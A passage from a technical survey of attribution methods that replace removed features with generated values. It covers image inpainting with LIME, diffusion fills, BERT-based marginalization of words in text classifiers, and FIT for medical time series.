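Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) found the opposite overall in *Inpainting Insights*. They compared plain LIME, LIME with DeepFill, and LIME with a newer inpainter, LaMa. They produced ten explanations for each of 100 images and measured how well the rankings of the top ten superpixels agreed, with 1 for complete agreement. Plain LIME scored 0.889, LaMa 0.852 and DeepFill 0.723. They suggest that inpainting adds variation because the content of a filled superpixel depends on which others are missing, whereas plain LIME always gives it the same colour.

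The two studies used different versions of plain LIME. Agarwal and Nguyen painted the superpixels grey, while Lindl and colleagues filled each superpixel with its mean colour, which may look less like a puzzle. Lindl and colleagues also measured how far the altered images were from real photographs, using a distance between distributions of network activations. The distance was 6.7 for LaMa, 30.5 for mean colours and 56.5 for DeepFill. Surprisingly, DeepFill did worse than flat patches of colour, perhaps partly because of the reimplementation they used. Stability therefore depends on both the inpainter and the plain fill it replaces.

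More realistic images improved the explanations only modestly. The mean saliency metric improved from −1.625 for plain LIME to −1.816 for the best of four LaMa versions that Lindl and colleagues tried, while the interquartile range across images was more than 1. The versions differed in how far the mask extended beyond each superpixel. Without a margin, LaMa could redraw the missing object from its leftover edges. In one picture, it restored three rose hips that the mask was supposed to remove.

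If the edges imply rose hips, a good conditional sampler should restore the rose hips. Extending the mask removes more than the superpixel being scored, so the attribution measures what the object adds rather than what those pixels add. The extended masks also overlap, which Lindl and colleagues give as another possible source of instability.

### The dispute over deletion and preservation

Agarwal and Nguyen prefer the deletion objective, while Chang and colleagues prefer preservation. Preservation requires DeepFill to draw a background around a lone object, which it was never trained to do and does badly. Replacing an object using the surrounding background, as deletion requires, is much closer to its training. In Agarwal and Nguyen's experiments, mask optimization with the deletion objective outperformed FIDO, with a localization error of 24.03 percent against 27.9 percent and a deletion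 score of 0.131 against 0.164.

These results are inconclusive because the two methods also search for masks in different ways. The simplified mask optimizer beat FIDO on both measures even when it filled the gaps with blur, so its advantage cannot come only from combining deletion with an inpainter. The deletion test may also favour masks that an optimizer found by deletion. A fair comparison would run the same search with both objectives and the same inpainter. Chang and colleagues did this, but judged the resulting maps by eye.

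Agarwal and Nguyen measured an error of 27.9 percent for FIDO, less than half the 57.0 percent that Chang and colleagues reported for the same method. Agarwal and Nguyen tested only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, and they chose the cut-off for each method's map on separate images instead of fixing it at 0.5. Differences in the test protocol can therefore change the error by far more than inpainting reduces it.

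Both criticisms are valid, since deletion gives the optimizer more ways to fool the classifier and preservation gives the inpainter a harder task. A better inpainter should help with both problems, but the choice of method would still depend on the goal. Preservation is needed to find which evidence is sufficient for a prediction, and deletion to find which evidence is necessary.

### One fill or an average over many

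The conditional value of a coalition is the classifier's average output over all plausible fills of the masked region. DeepFill and LaMa return a single completion for a given image and mask, so running them again on the same input adds no information. Suppose that 60 percent of plausible fills give the class a probability of 0.9 and the others give it 0.1. The true average is 0.58, but an inpainter that always produces the most common kind of fill gives 0.9, no matter how many times it is run.

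A random infiller gives 0.9 or 0.1 on each draw, but the average over $M$ draws approaches 0.58 as $M$ grows. The standard error of that average is about 0.39 for one draw, 0.12 for ten and 0.04 for a hundred. Each draw requires one run of the infiller and one of the classifier. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a sliding-window method must therefore run each model once per sample for every window. Agarwal and Nguyen's sliding patch has 4,356 positions, and DeepFill takes about 0.2 seconds per image, so one fill per position takes about 15 minutes. Ten fills per position from an equally fast random infiller would take almost two and a half hours.

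For methods that already average over many masks, such as LIME and FIDO, repeated fills are a poor use of computing time. Let $V_{\text{mask}}$ be the variance between masks and $V_{\text{fill}}$ the variance between fills of the same mask. With $K$ independent masks and $M$ fills of each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(V_{\text{mask}} + \frac{V_{\text{fill}}}{M}\right) = \frac{M\,V_{\text{mask}} + V_{\text{fill}}}{KM}.$$

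For a fixed total of $KM$ fills, this is smallest when $M = 1$, so it is better to draw a new mask for each fill. This does not help when the mask is fixed, as with a sliding patch at one position or the removal of one particular object. With a single random fill, the score then depends on which fill was drawn.

### How a diffusion model keeps the known pixels

Diffusion models can produce varied fills, and they now draw much better pictures than the inpainters of 2018. Such a model learns to remove noise from images. During training, an image $x$ appears at many noise levels,

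$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ increases. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step.

One cannot simply put noise in the hole and run the model. As *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). Active galactic nuclei identification using diffusion-based inpainting* (2025) explains, the network expects the whole image to have the same noise level, so it would also alter the clean pixels. RePaint, an algorithm from 2022, avoids this without retraining the model. At every step it adds the right amount of noise to the original image and pastes the kept pixels over the model's output:

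$$x_{t-1} = z \odot \left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon\right) + (1 - z) \odot x^{\text{gen}}_{t-1}.$$

Here $x^{\text{gen}}_{t-1}$ is the model's output after one denoising step from $x_t$. In the last step the noise is zero, so the kept pixels return exactly to their original values.

*MGE-LDM* (2025) points out that the noise on the kept pixels is independent of the generated region, so the two parts may not fit together. RePaint therefore adds noise back to the combined image and repeats the step, ten times by default according to *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026). With 100 noise levels, one fill takes about 1,000 runs of the network, and a LIME explanation with 1,000 samples would take about a million.

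Even with a perfect diffusion model, the result may not be a correct conditional sample. *DiffPuter* (2024), which fills gaps in tables by a similar procedure, offers a proof that it samples exactly from the model's conditional distribution. But Rout, Parulekar and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Theoretical Justification for Image Inpainting using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that RePaint is biased even in a simple linear setting with two noise levels, and they propose a correction. *CSDI* (2021) calls the general approach an approximation, because the model is given only noisy versions of the known values while it generates the missing ones.

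The alternative is to train a model that receives the known region as an extra input at every step. *Incomplete Data, Complete Dynamics* (2025) describes Palette as a model of this kind. *LanPaint* (2025) presents a faster sampler that needs no retraining and fills square holes in pictures of faces in ten steps. Its perceptual error was 0.103, against 0.111 for a version of RePaint with the same number of steps. Fills that look good score well on this measure, but attribution also needs fills that vary as much as real images would.

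### Diffusion fills in explanations

Heavy computation has limited the use of diffusion models in attribution. Lindl and colleagues chose LaMa because they considered diffusion too computationally demanding for the 1,000 or so samples in a LIME explanation. On their GPU, an explanation took 4.4 seconds with plain LIME, 8.7 with DeepFill and 12.1 with LaMa. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites five days on one GPU for Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, to generate 50,000 images. At that rate of 8.6 seconds per image, 1,000 fills would take about 2.4 hours.

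Researchers used generative inpainting to explain a network that detects harbour seals in drone photographs. A segmentation network outlined the detected seals in 44 photographs, and Stable Diffusion replaced them with ice or water in 100 steps, always with the same random seed. The detector then found no seals in 36 of the 44 photographs (82 percent). The researchers concluded that it relies more on the seals' shape than on their surroundings. When they instead pasted the seals onto 660 new backgrounds, the detector missed them in only 6.4 percent of cases, which supports this conclusion.

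The reported mean confidence for the eight photographs with remaining detections is 0.108, but the detector only accepts detections above 0.40. The mean probably covers all 44 photographs, with 36 counted as zero, which would put the average for the eight at about 0.59. Either the detector was responding to something else in these eight photographs, or the fill still contained something like a seal. A grey patch would probably have prevented most detections too, so the 82 percent does not measure what the diffusion model adds.

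Replacing seals with boats showed that the detector's output can depend heavily on a single fill. Only 20 of the 44 attempts produced a plausible boat, and the detector classified half of those as seals. In one case, two replacements looked similar, but the detector found no seal in one and detected a seal with a confidence of 0.45 in the other. With a single seed, there is no way to tell how typical either result is.

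Some related methods use diffusion models without estimating a conditional value. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) steers the fill with the classifier's gradient until the prediction changes. The resulting fill shows what would change the decision, but it is not a typical sample from the data. *DEPICT* (2024) shuffles concepts between image captions and generates entirely new images from them to measure which concepts matter across a dataset. It works only if the classifier is accurate on generated images and if changing one concept does not alter the others.

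The largest of these experiments tested models that describe pictures. In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) used Nano Banana 2, a commercial image generator, to remove 1,306 objects, one at a time, from 307 photographs. Human annotators checked that the objects were gone. The paper scores each object by how much removing it changed the meaning of the description, which is a leave-one-out score with one fill per object. The 19 models agreed with people on the most important object in 57 to 65 percent of the scenes, while two groups of people agreed with each other in 73 percent.

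Wen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with an older kind of inpainter, and the gap between models and people remained. This is good evidence that their overall conclusion does not depend on the image generator, though the scores for individual objects may.

The generator can also change pixels outside the mask. When it removed a television with a pink light, it also removed the pink glow on the wall. The new picture is plausible, since a room without the television would have no glow. But the glow was outside the mask and should have stayed, so the television's score now includes the glow's effect. These outside changes were only weakly correlated with object size (about 0.17), and they affected people and nearly all of the models to a similar degree. They matter little for comparing models with people, but they matter more for an explanation meant to score each region separately.

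## Marginalizing removed words with masked language models

Text is easier to fill in than images in one respect. A missing word has a limited number of possible replacements, so an explainer can run the classifier on every plausible one and average the results instead of using a few random fills. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to explain text classifiers. It fills in words with BERT, a 2018 language model trained to guess hidden words from the words on both sides.

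Earlier methods replaced a word with the token for unknown words or with a padding token, which normally fills out short inputs. Both produce sentences unlike those in the training data. In one example, a classifier gave the review "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890, so the comma appeared to contribute to the positive prediction.

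### Averaging over BERT's guesses

Input marginalization computes the score of word $i$ in four steps:

1. Hide the word behind BERT's mask token. BERT then gives a probability for each of the 30,522 tokens (words and pieces of words) in its vocabulary.
2. Put each candidate $w$ in the gap and run the classifier on the completed sentence.
3. Average the outputs, weighted by BERT's probabilities:

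$$p(c \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{w} p_{\text{BERT}}(w \mid x_{-i})\; p(c \mid x_{-i}, w).$$

4. Subtract the log odds of this average from the log odds of the original prediction. This is the weight of evidence used earlier for image patches.

For the comma, Kim and colleagues list two alternatives. BERT gives "a" a probability of 0.009 and "not" a probability of 0.002, and the classifier's outputs with these words are 0.977 and 0.457. Suppose that BERT gives the comma itself a probability of 0.9 and that there are no other candidates. The average is then

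$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.979 + 0.009 \times 0.977 + 0.002 \times 0.457}{0.9 + 0.009 + 0.002} \approx 0.978,$$

and the comma scores 0.08 bits. With the padding token it would score 2.5 bits. The word "not" would change the output a great deal, but it is too unlikely to affect the average.

A word gets a high score when its likely replacements would change the prediction. If BERT assigned equal probability to "great", "no" and "not" before "fun", and the classifier's outputs with those words were 0.979, 0.05 and 0.05, the average would be 0.36 and "great" would score 6.4 bits.

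Running the classifier on the entire vocabulary for every word takes a lot of computation, so the method skips candidates with a probability below $10^{-5}$ and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. This leaves 791 candidates on average, and the resulting scores correlate at 0.9999 with those from the full calculation. A twenty-word sentence still takes about 16,000 runs of the classifier. Raising the cut-off to $10^{-3}$ leaves 33 candidates and a correlation of 0.9928, higher than the 0.9823 from always using the 100 most likely candidates. A probability cut-off adapts to each position, which may have one plausible filler or hundreds.

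Removing two words together requires their joint distribution. BERT predicts each masked position separately, so filling both gaps in "She lives in ___ ___" independently could produce "New Angeles". Kim and colleagues avoid this by filling the gaps in sequence:

$$p(w_i, w_j \mid x_{-ij}) = p(w_j \mid x_{-ij})\; p(w_i \mid x_{-ij}, w_j).$$

BERT first predicts word $j$ with words $i$ and $j$ both masked. For each candidate for $j$, BERT then predicts word $i$ with that candidate in the sentence. With 791 candidates per gap, one pair of words would require more than 600,000 classifier runs.

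### Evidence from film reviews

Kim and colleagues ran their main tests on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. They changed the deletion test to replace the highest-scoring words with BERT's guesses instead of a blank, and stopped after 20 percent of the words because BERT's guesses get worse as more of the sentence is missing. Over 700 sentences, the average area under the curve, where lower is better, was 0.4972 for input marginalization, 0.5170 for the unknown-word token and 0.5284 for the padding token.

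SST-2 also has sentiment labels for individual words. Over 500 explanations, neutral words had an average score of 0.053 with input marginalization and 0.175 with padding. This evidence would be stronger with the averages for positive and negative words, because a method that shrinks all scores would also shrink those of neutral words. In a related test on 100 sentences, 72 percent of the positive words were among the ten highest-scoring words with input marginalization and 64 percent with padding, though ten words is about half of a typical SST sentence.

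In one example, the word "bit" softened "disappointing" in a negative review. Input marginalization scored "bit" as evidence against the negative label, but padding missed this effect. The marginalization score compares "bit" with words that could have stood in its place, such as "very", which would have made the review harsher.

The scores also depend on the language model. In one comparison, the words "film" and "movie" scored 0.256 and 0.631 with the standard version of BERT, but 0.007 and 0.321 with a version further trained on SST-2. Kim and colleagues consider the lower scores more reasonable, since neither word expresses an opinion. The classifier was the same in both cases. The scores probably fell because the further training raised the probability that BERT assigns to these words in film reviews.

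### Sampling instead of enumerating

Harbecke and Alt (2020) independently developed much the same method in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*. They draw 100 replacements from BERT for each word and use the difference in probability instead of log odds. With 100 draws, the standard error of the average is at most 0.05.

They argue that deletion confuses a word's meaning with its role in the grammar. Suppose a classifier treats ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting almost any word from a positive review would then lower the probability of "positive", and deleting words from a negative review would change nothing, whatever the words mean. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, a longer treatment from 2021, predicts that this problem will grow as models learn more about syntax.

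For example, a classifier correctly labelled the SST-2 phrase "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. Deleting "forced" gave it a low score because the other words are negative enough on their own. Replacing it with words drawn from BERT gave it a high score because the classifier's probability of "negative" fell below 0.001 for "warm" and "beautiful", though it stayed at 1 for "cold" and "low". BERT's most common replacement, drawn nine times out of 100, was "familiar", which sounds unnatural because it repeats the next word.

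Harbecke and Alt propose a second score, the standard deviation of the classifier's outputs over the replacements. It measures how sensitive the classifier is to the position in the sentence and doesn't depend on the original word.

Harbecke and Alt compared their scores with those from deletion on three tasks. The average correlation was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for sentiment and only 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The correlation on grammar is probably low because deletion often creates the errors the classifier is trained to detect, while BERT's replacements tend not to. These results show that the choice of replacement matters, but not which explanation is right. Harbecke and Alt did not test this because, they argued, no general evaluation for explanations exists.

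### A ranking that reverses with the test

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, reproduced the results of Kim and colleagues but challenged the conclusion. They suspected that a deletion test in which BERT replaces the words would favour an explanation that also uses BERT. They therefore ran the test both with BERT's replacements and with a simpler method that drops the word and closes the gap. Besides SST-2, they used e-SNLI, in which a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

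| Explanation method | SST-2, test deletes words | SST-2, test uses BERT | e-SNLI, test deletes words | e-SNLI, test uses BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input marginalization | 0.4732 | 0.4922 | 0.3912 | 0.2816 |
| Padding token | 0.4374 | 0.4970 | 0.2798 | 0.3240 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.4464 | 0.5047 | 0.3742 | 0.3636 |
| Dropping the word | 0.4241 | 0.5065 | 0.2506 | 0.3328 |

Lower scores are better. When the test deletes words, dropping the word is the best method and input marginalization is the worst. Input marginalization is the best when the test uses BERT, and on SST-2 dropping the word is then the worst. Pham and colleagues found the same reversal on SST-2 when they used RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, as the infiller.

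To save time, they averaged over the ten most likely candidates, which account for 81 percent of the probability on SST-2. The resulting scores had an average correlation of only 0.72 with those from the original cut-off. This matters little for the reversal, because the version with the original cut-off scored 0.4783 under plain deletion, slightly worse than the version with ten candidates. The low correlation is a larger concern for their other experiments, which all used ten candidates.

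### Retraining and human highlights

A test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") can avoid this bias. It deletes the highest-scoring words from every example in the training and test sets, trains a new classifier on the shortened texts and measures its accuracy. Because the new classifier is trained on texts with gaps, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar input. A better explanation gives high scores to more useful words, so deleting them leaves the new classifier less accurate.

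Pham and colleagues trained five classifiers at each setting on SST-2. The original accuracy was 92.6 percent.

| Words deleted, chosen by | 10 percent | 20 percent | 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the word | 74.6% | 68.9% | 67.9% |
| Input marginalization | 76.2% | 70.1% | 66.5% |
| Random choice | 89.2% | 87.8% | 85.6% |

Both methods find words that matter, but neither is clearly better. The differences were even smaller in a version of ROAR in which BERT replaces the words. Only one of the six comparisons, at 10 percent deletion, was statistically significant ($p = 0.037$). It favoured dropping the word, but one such result in six could easily be chance.

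The other test compared the explanations with words that people had marked as supporting the correct label, and simple deletion did better. The comparison used the F1 score, which combines the share of highlighted words that people had marked with the share of marked words that were highlighted. On film reviews, deletion scored 0.534 and input marginalization scored 0.519. On e-SNLI, counting only words that at least three annotators had marked, the scores were 0.521 and 0.457. The gap was largest on MultiRC, a question-answering task with texts of about 300 tokens, where the scores were 0.232 and 0.093. Deletion found 29 percent of the marked tokens there, and input marginalization found 6 percent.

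Input marginalization did better than deletion only on film reviews, where 51 percent of the words it highlighted were correct, compared with 48 percent for deletion. Human highlights show what people find relevant, which may differ from what the classifier uses. MultiRC is also a weak test because the classifier was right only 69 percent of the time.

### Words that the context gives away

Pham and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to predictable words, which tend to get low leave-one-out scores under conditional removal. BERT's top prediction was the original word in 49 percent of cases on film reviews, 59 percent on e-SNLI and 65 percent on MultiRC. When the top prediction was correct, its average probability was between 0.81 and 0.86.

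Their clearest example is "hot air balloons", in a sentence pair where people had marked "hot" and "air" as important. Given the other two words, BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997 and "air" with 0.9877, so both words get attribution scores near zero. The scores stayed near zero each of the three times Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's last layer with random values, so they can't provide much information about the classifier.

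The effect also appeared in the averages. On SST-2, randomizing the last layer changed the sign of 62 percent of the scores from input marginalization and 71 percent of those from deletion. On e-SNLI, the figures were 50 and 56 percent. The average change in the size of the scores was about one and a half times as large for deletion as for input marginalization.

Pham and colleagues conclude that a word with a probability of 0.81 can score at most 0.19. This limit applies to differences in probability, such as those Harbecke and Alt use, but input marginalization uses log odds, for which the limit is much looser. If the classifier is 99.9 percent confident and every replacement would reduce its output to zero, a word that BERT predicts with a probability of 0.82 can score up to 7.8 bits, while "hot" can score at most 0.4. The problem is serious for words that the context almost fully determines,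 but less so for the average correct guess.

Leaving the original word out of the average could fix this problem, but for "hot" the classifier would then have to run on text that is nearly impossible according to BERT, which gives the other candidates a combined probability of 0.0003. Pham and colleagues suggest that the method may be more useful for whole phrases. If all of "hot air balloons" were hidden, BERT could no longer restore each word from the other two.

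### One missing word and many

The other reason Pham and colleagues give is that the problem BERT was supposed to solve is small when only one word is missing. They measured how far classification accuracy fell with each kind of change:

| Change to the text | Film reviews | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.5 points | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| One token replaced by BERT | 2.2 points | 4.9 points | 0.2 points |
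| Many tokens deleted by LIME | 16.4 points | 25.7 points | 17.9 points |

Removing a single token takes away about 5 percent of a film review sentence and 0.3 percent of a MultiRC text, so most of the evidence remains. Readers can usually understand a sentence with one word missing, and the BERT-based classifiers could evidently handle one too. On e-SNLI, fluent replacements caused almost the same loss as deletion, which suggests that the loss came mainly from missing information, not broken grammar.

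LIME deletes about half of the words on average, which makes a text both less informative and less grammatical. Its much larger losses combine these two effects. Filling the gaps can repair only the grammar, but LIME's deletions leave far more grammatical damage to repair.

To test this, Pham and colleagues added BERT to LIME. They filled each gap with BERT's most likely word, because averaging over many candidates for so many gaps would have been too slow. The new version did better under ROAR, where lower accuracy is better. When the top 10, 20 and 30 percent of words were deleted, accuracy was 75.5, 75.3 and 77.5 percent with plain LIME and 74.0, 72.2 and 70.8 percent with BERT. The new version also did better when BERT replaced the words in the test, although the difference at 30 percent was only 0.1 points. Because the gain also appears when words are deleted, it doesn't come only from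 using BERT in both the method and the test.

But the gain did not make LIME the best method. Dropping one word at a time gave lower accuracy than LIME with BERT at 20 and 30 percent deletion (68.9 and 67.9 percent), and it needed far fewer runs of the classifier.

BERT did not improve LIME's agreement with human highlights. The F1 score fell slightly, from 0.568 to 0.557, and training BERT further on SST-2 made no difference. This test differs from ROAR, which credits any word from which a new classifier can learn the label, including words that people would not think to mark. Pham and colleagues suggest that the BERT version picks out more discriminative words, and some of these may lie outside the human highlights. This would fit its slightly lower share of correct words, 46 percent against 48. But the differences are small and may only show that realistic text has little effect on how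 well an explanation matches human judgment.

Shapley values also require filling many words at once. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) compared replacements from a language model with words taken from random sentences in the dataset (marginal removal). The comparison used classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, with 1,000 samples per explanation. For the BERT classifiers, random words gave better explanations on two collections of reviews and on a task like e-SNLI. The tests replaced words with padding tokens, so neither method gained an advantage from being tested with its own replacements. Tests that deleted the words instead gave similar results.

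This is weaker evidence against conditional removal than it appears, because the two methods also differed in their vocabulary. Random words came from the dataset itself, while the standard language model had been trained on general text. When Lu trained BERT further on the datasets, the conditional explanations improved significantly. Part of the original gap therefore probably came from the infilling model's lack of training on similar text.

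Lu also shows how a single replacement can distort a score. In the review "plot is fun but confusing", one sample replaced "confusing" with "brief". The classifier then gave "negative" a probability of 0.03 with "plot" and 0.51 when "practice" replaced it. "Plot" seemed to count strongly against the negative label in this sample, but only because "practice" sounded worse. To correct for this, Lu gives less weight to samples in which the replacement word, on its own, makes the classifier confident. This improved both methods in the tests, but it changes only one side of each comparison, so the scores no longer add up to the total change in output the way Shapley values do.

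### Explaining generative models

A classifier has a fixed set of labels, while a generative language model chooses each next token from its entire vocabulary. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, use infilling to explain these choices. Their method starts with random scores for the tokens of the prompt and repeats the following steps:

1. Choose 30 percent of the tokens at random and replace them with predictions from RoBERTa.
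2. Measure how far the probability of the model's original next token falls.
3. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower the others in proportion to the fall.

The process stops when the original next token is still among the explained model's top three predictions after RoBERTa replaces the 70 percent of tokens with the lowest scores. In one example, the model wrote "Nashville" after a story about a trip to Tennessee. The method gave high scores to "Tennessee" and "city" and mostly low scores to an unrelated sentence about a phone call.

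Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other attribution methods on six GPT and OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. It had the best score in 17 of 18 averages over tasks or models. But the other methods differ from it in many ways besides the infiller, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether realistic replacements help.

A separate experiment changed only the source of the replacements. The process took an average of 108 to 364 steps with RoBERTa, depending on the model, and 3,126 to 4,878 with random words from the vocabulary. But random words scored better for all six models on a test of how much the prediction changes when important tokens are partly removed. For the largest OPT model, the score was 9.4 with random words and 7.5 with RoBERTa. On a second test, which keeps the important tokens, random words were better for four of the six models. These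 results show that RoBERTa was faster but not more accurate, although Zhao and Shan describe the alternatives as performing poorly.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, explain whole summaries and answers. Their framework first scores the sentences of a long input, then divides the most important ones into phrases or words and scores those. The largest of their three models had 20 billion parameters. They tried filling masked words with BERT and found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string, although they give no figures. Their main methods change at most three units at a time, which keeps most of the text intact, so the findings of Pham and colleagues suggest BERT would help little.

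Attributing generated text also requires deciding what to hold fixed, because the words a model has already written become part of its input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that an attribution score therefore has no meaning until the user specifies what it should explain. Suppose a prompt mentions Japan and the answer begins with "Tokyo". If "Tokyo" is kept, replacing "Japan" in the prompt may hardly affect the next word, because "Tokyo" already supplies the same information. If the model writes the answer again from the start, "Tokyo" may never appear.

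Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer both versions. One measures the probability of each token in the original answer, keeping the answer's earlier words fixed. The other lets the model write a new answer to the altered prompt and measures how similar it is to the original. The two versions ranked the parts of the input noticeably differently. Machine-learning practitioners who compared them on ten news summaries more often judged the second version's explanations to be better, but their judgments measure how convincing an explanation looks, not whether it is correct.

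## Generating replacement values in time series

An intensive-care unit may record 28 measurements of a patient every hour, and a model can update its estimate of the patient's risk after each new set. An explanation covering 48 hours must then score 1,344 readings. Since each reading is one sensor's value at one time, an infiller can use several kinds of evidence to replace it.

### Past, present and future evidence

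Suppose we remove a patient's heart rate at 3 pm. An infiller could predict it from the readings up to 2 pm, from the blood pressure at 3 pm, or from the heart rate at 4 pm. If it uses only the past, the attribution score measures the effect of whatever the earlier readings didn't predict. If it also uses the other sensors at 3 pm, the score measures what the heart rate adds to them. If it uses later readings as well, it can interpolate, and will often restore the removed value almost exactly.

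Suppose each reading in a series is standardized, has a correlation $r$ with the one before, and depends on earlier readings only through that one. Past readings then leave a share $1 - r^2$ of a reading's variance unexplained, while the readings on both sides leave $(1 - r^2)/(1 + r^2)$. With $r = 0.9$, these shares are 19 and 10.5 percent. In a linear model, the average squared leave-one-out score is proportional to the unexplained share, so also using the next reading nearly halves that average. For the same model, the typical size of a score therefore falls by about a quarter.

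Later readings are also poorly suited to generating replacement values for a model that makes hourly predictions, because a 3 pm prediction couldn't have used the 4 pm heart rate. This objection doesn't apply to a model that classifies a complete recording, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG).

### How FIT scores a reading

FIT, short for Feature Importance in Time, conditions on the past and on the kept readings at the current step. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, designed it to measure how much of the latest change in a prediction a set of readings can account for. Let $X_{1:t}$ be all readings up to time $t$, and $x_{S,t}$ the readings at time $t$ from the sensors in $S$. The method works as follows:

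1. Train a recurrent network, which processes a series step by step and carries a summary of the past, to predict the next readings of all sensors. Its output is a multivariate normal distribution that includes the correlations between sensors.
2. Keep $x_{S,t}$ and everything before time $t$. Draw the other readings at time $t$ from the predicted distribution, conditioned on $x_{S,t}$.
3. Run the model on each completed series and average its predictions. This gives $p(y \mid X_{1:t-1}, x_{S,t})$.
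4. Compare this average with the model's actual predictions at times $t$ and $t-1$.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly a distribution $Q$ approximates a distribution $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log_2 \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the distributions are the same and large when $Q$ gives little probability to outcomes that are likely under $P$. FIT subtracts the shift that $S$ leaves unexplained from the total shift since the previous step:

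$$I(S,t) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid X_{1:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{1:t-1})\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid X_{1:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{1:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big).$$

For example, suppose a model gives a patient a 0.2 probability of deteriorating at 2 pm and 0.8 at 3 pm. The total shift is

$$0.8 \log_2 \frac{0.8}{0.2} + 0.2 \log_2 \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 1.2 \text{ bits}.$$

If we keep only the 3 pm heart rate and draw the other readings three times, the model might output 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75. The average is 0.70, which leaves 0.04 bits unexplained, so the heart rate scores 1.16 bits. If keeping only the temperature gives 0.2, the temperature scores zero. A reading that moves the output the wrong way, to 0.1, scores −0.77 bits.

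Most of the methods described so far remove the feature they score, but FIT keeps it and removes the others. Two sensors that carry the same information can therefore both score highly, whereas conditional leave-one-out would score both zero. Like conditional Shapley values, FIT can also give a nonzero score to a sensor the model doesn't use.

Another weakness is using the model's previous prediction as the starting point. If a model raises its risk estimate from 0.2 to 0.3 only because another hour has passed, the total shift is 0.04 bits. The new readings don't affect the prediction, so nothing is left unexplained and every reading scores 0.04 bits. Starting from the average prediction over generated values for all sensors at time $t$ would avoid this.

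### Tests on synthetic and hospital data

Tonekaboni and colleagues used three synthetic datasets in which they knew which readings were important. In Spike, the label changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one of three independent series. In State, a hidden state determines which sensor controls the label, and the important reading is that sensor's value when the state changes. Switch-Feature is similar to State but has three states and smoother series.

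The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when the truly important readings rank at the top. Marginal replacement fills in each removed reading with a draw from that sensor's overall distribution. Integrated gradients uses the slope of the model's output instead of removing readings.

| Method | Spike | State | Switch-Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.866 | 0.171 | 0.159 |
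| Marginal replacement | 0.932 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.671 | 0.041 | 0.045 |

FIT did much better on the two harder datasets, but these datasets count only readings at a change of state as important, which suits FIT because it measures changes in the prediction. On Spike, marginal replacement did better.

Another experiment kept the FIT score and changed only the source of the replacement values. FIT had an AUPRC of 0.15 with the learned generator and 0.03 with either the last value or the mean. Given a random pair of one important and one unimportant reading, FIT ranked the important one higher 72 percent of the time with the generator, 53 percent with the last value and 48 percent with the mean, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is good evidence that FIT needs a learned generator, although the experiment did not include marginal draws.

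The hospital tests used MIMIC-III, a database of about 40,000 intensive-care patients. Tonekaboni and colleagues removed each method's highest-scoring readings by replacing them with the sensor's previous value. They then measured the fall in the model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one. For a model that predicts death within 48 hours, removing the top 5 percent of readings lowered the AUROC by 0.046 with FIT, 0.045 with the gradient-based method DeepLIFT and 0.023 with marginal replacement. Removing the top 50 readings per patient lowered it by 0.133 with FIT and 0.095 with the next-best method. That second test included only patients whose risk had changed sharply, which again suits FIT because its score is based on change.

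FIT was less successful at explaining a model that predicts treatments such as ventilation. With 50 readings removed, its drop of 0.050 was smaller than those of five other methods, including one that replaces readings with uniform random values (0.058). It was also slow, taking 353 seconds to score 200 patients, compared with 190 for marginal replacement and 5 for DeepLIFT.

### Delayed effects and WinIT

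FIT measures a reading's effect only on the prediction made at the same step, so it would miss the effect that a drug dose or a fall in blood pressure may have on a prediction hours later. Removing the single reading and checking later predictions doesn't solve this either, because the sensor's next readings often reveal the missing value.

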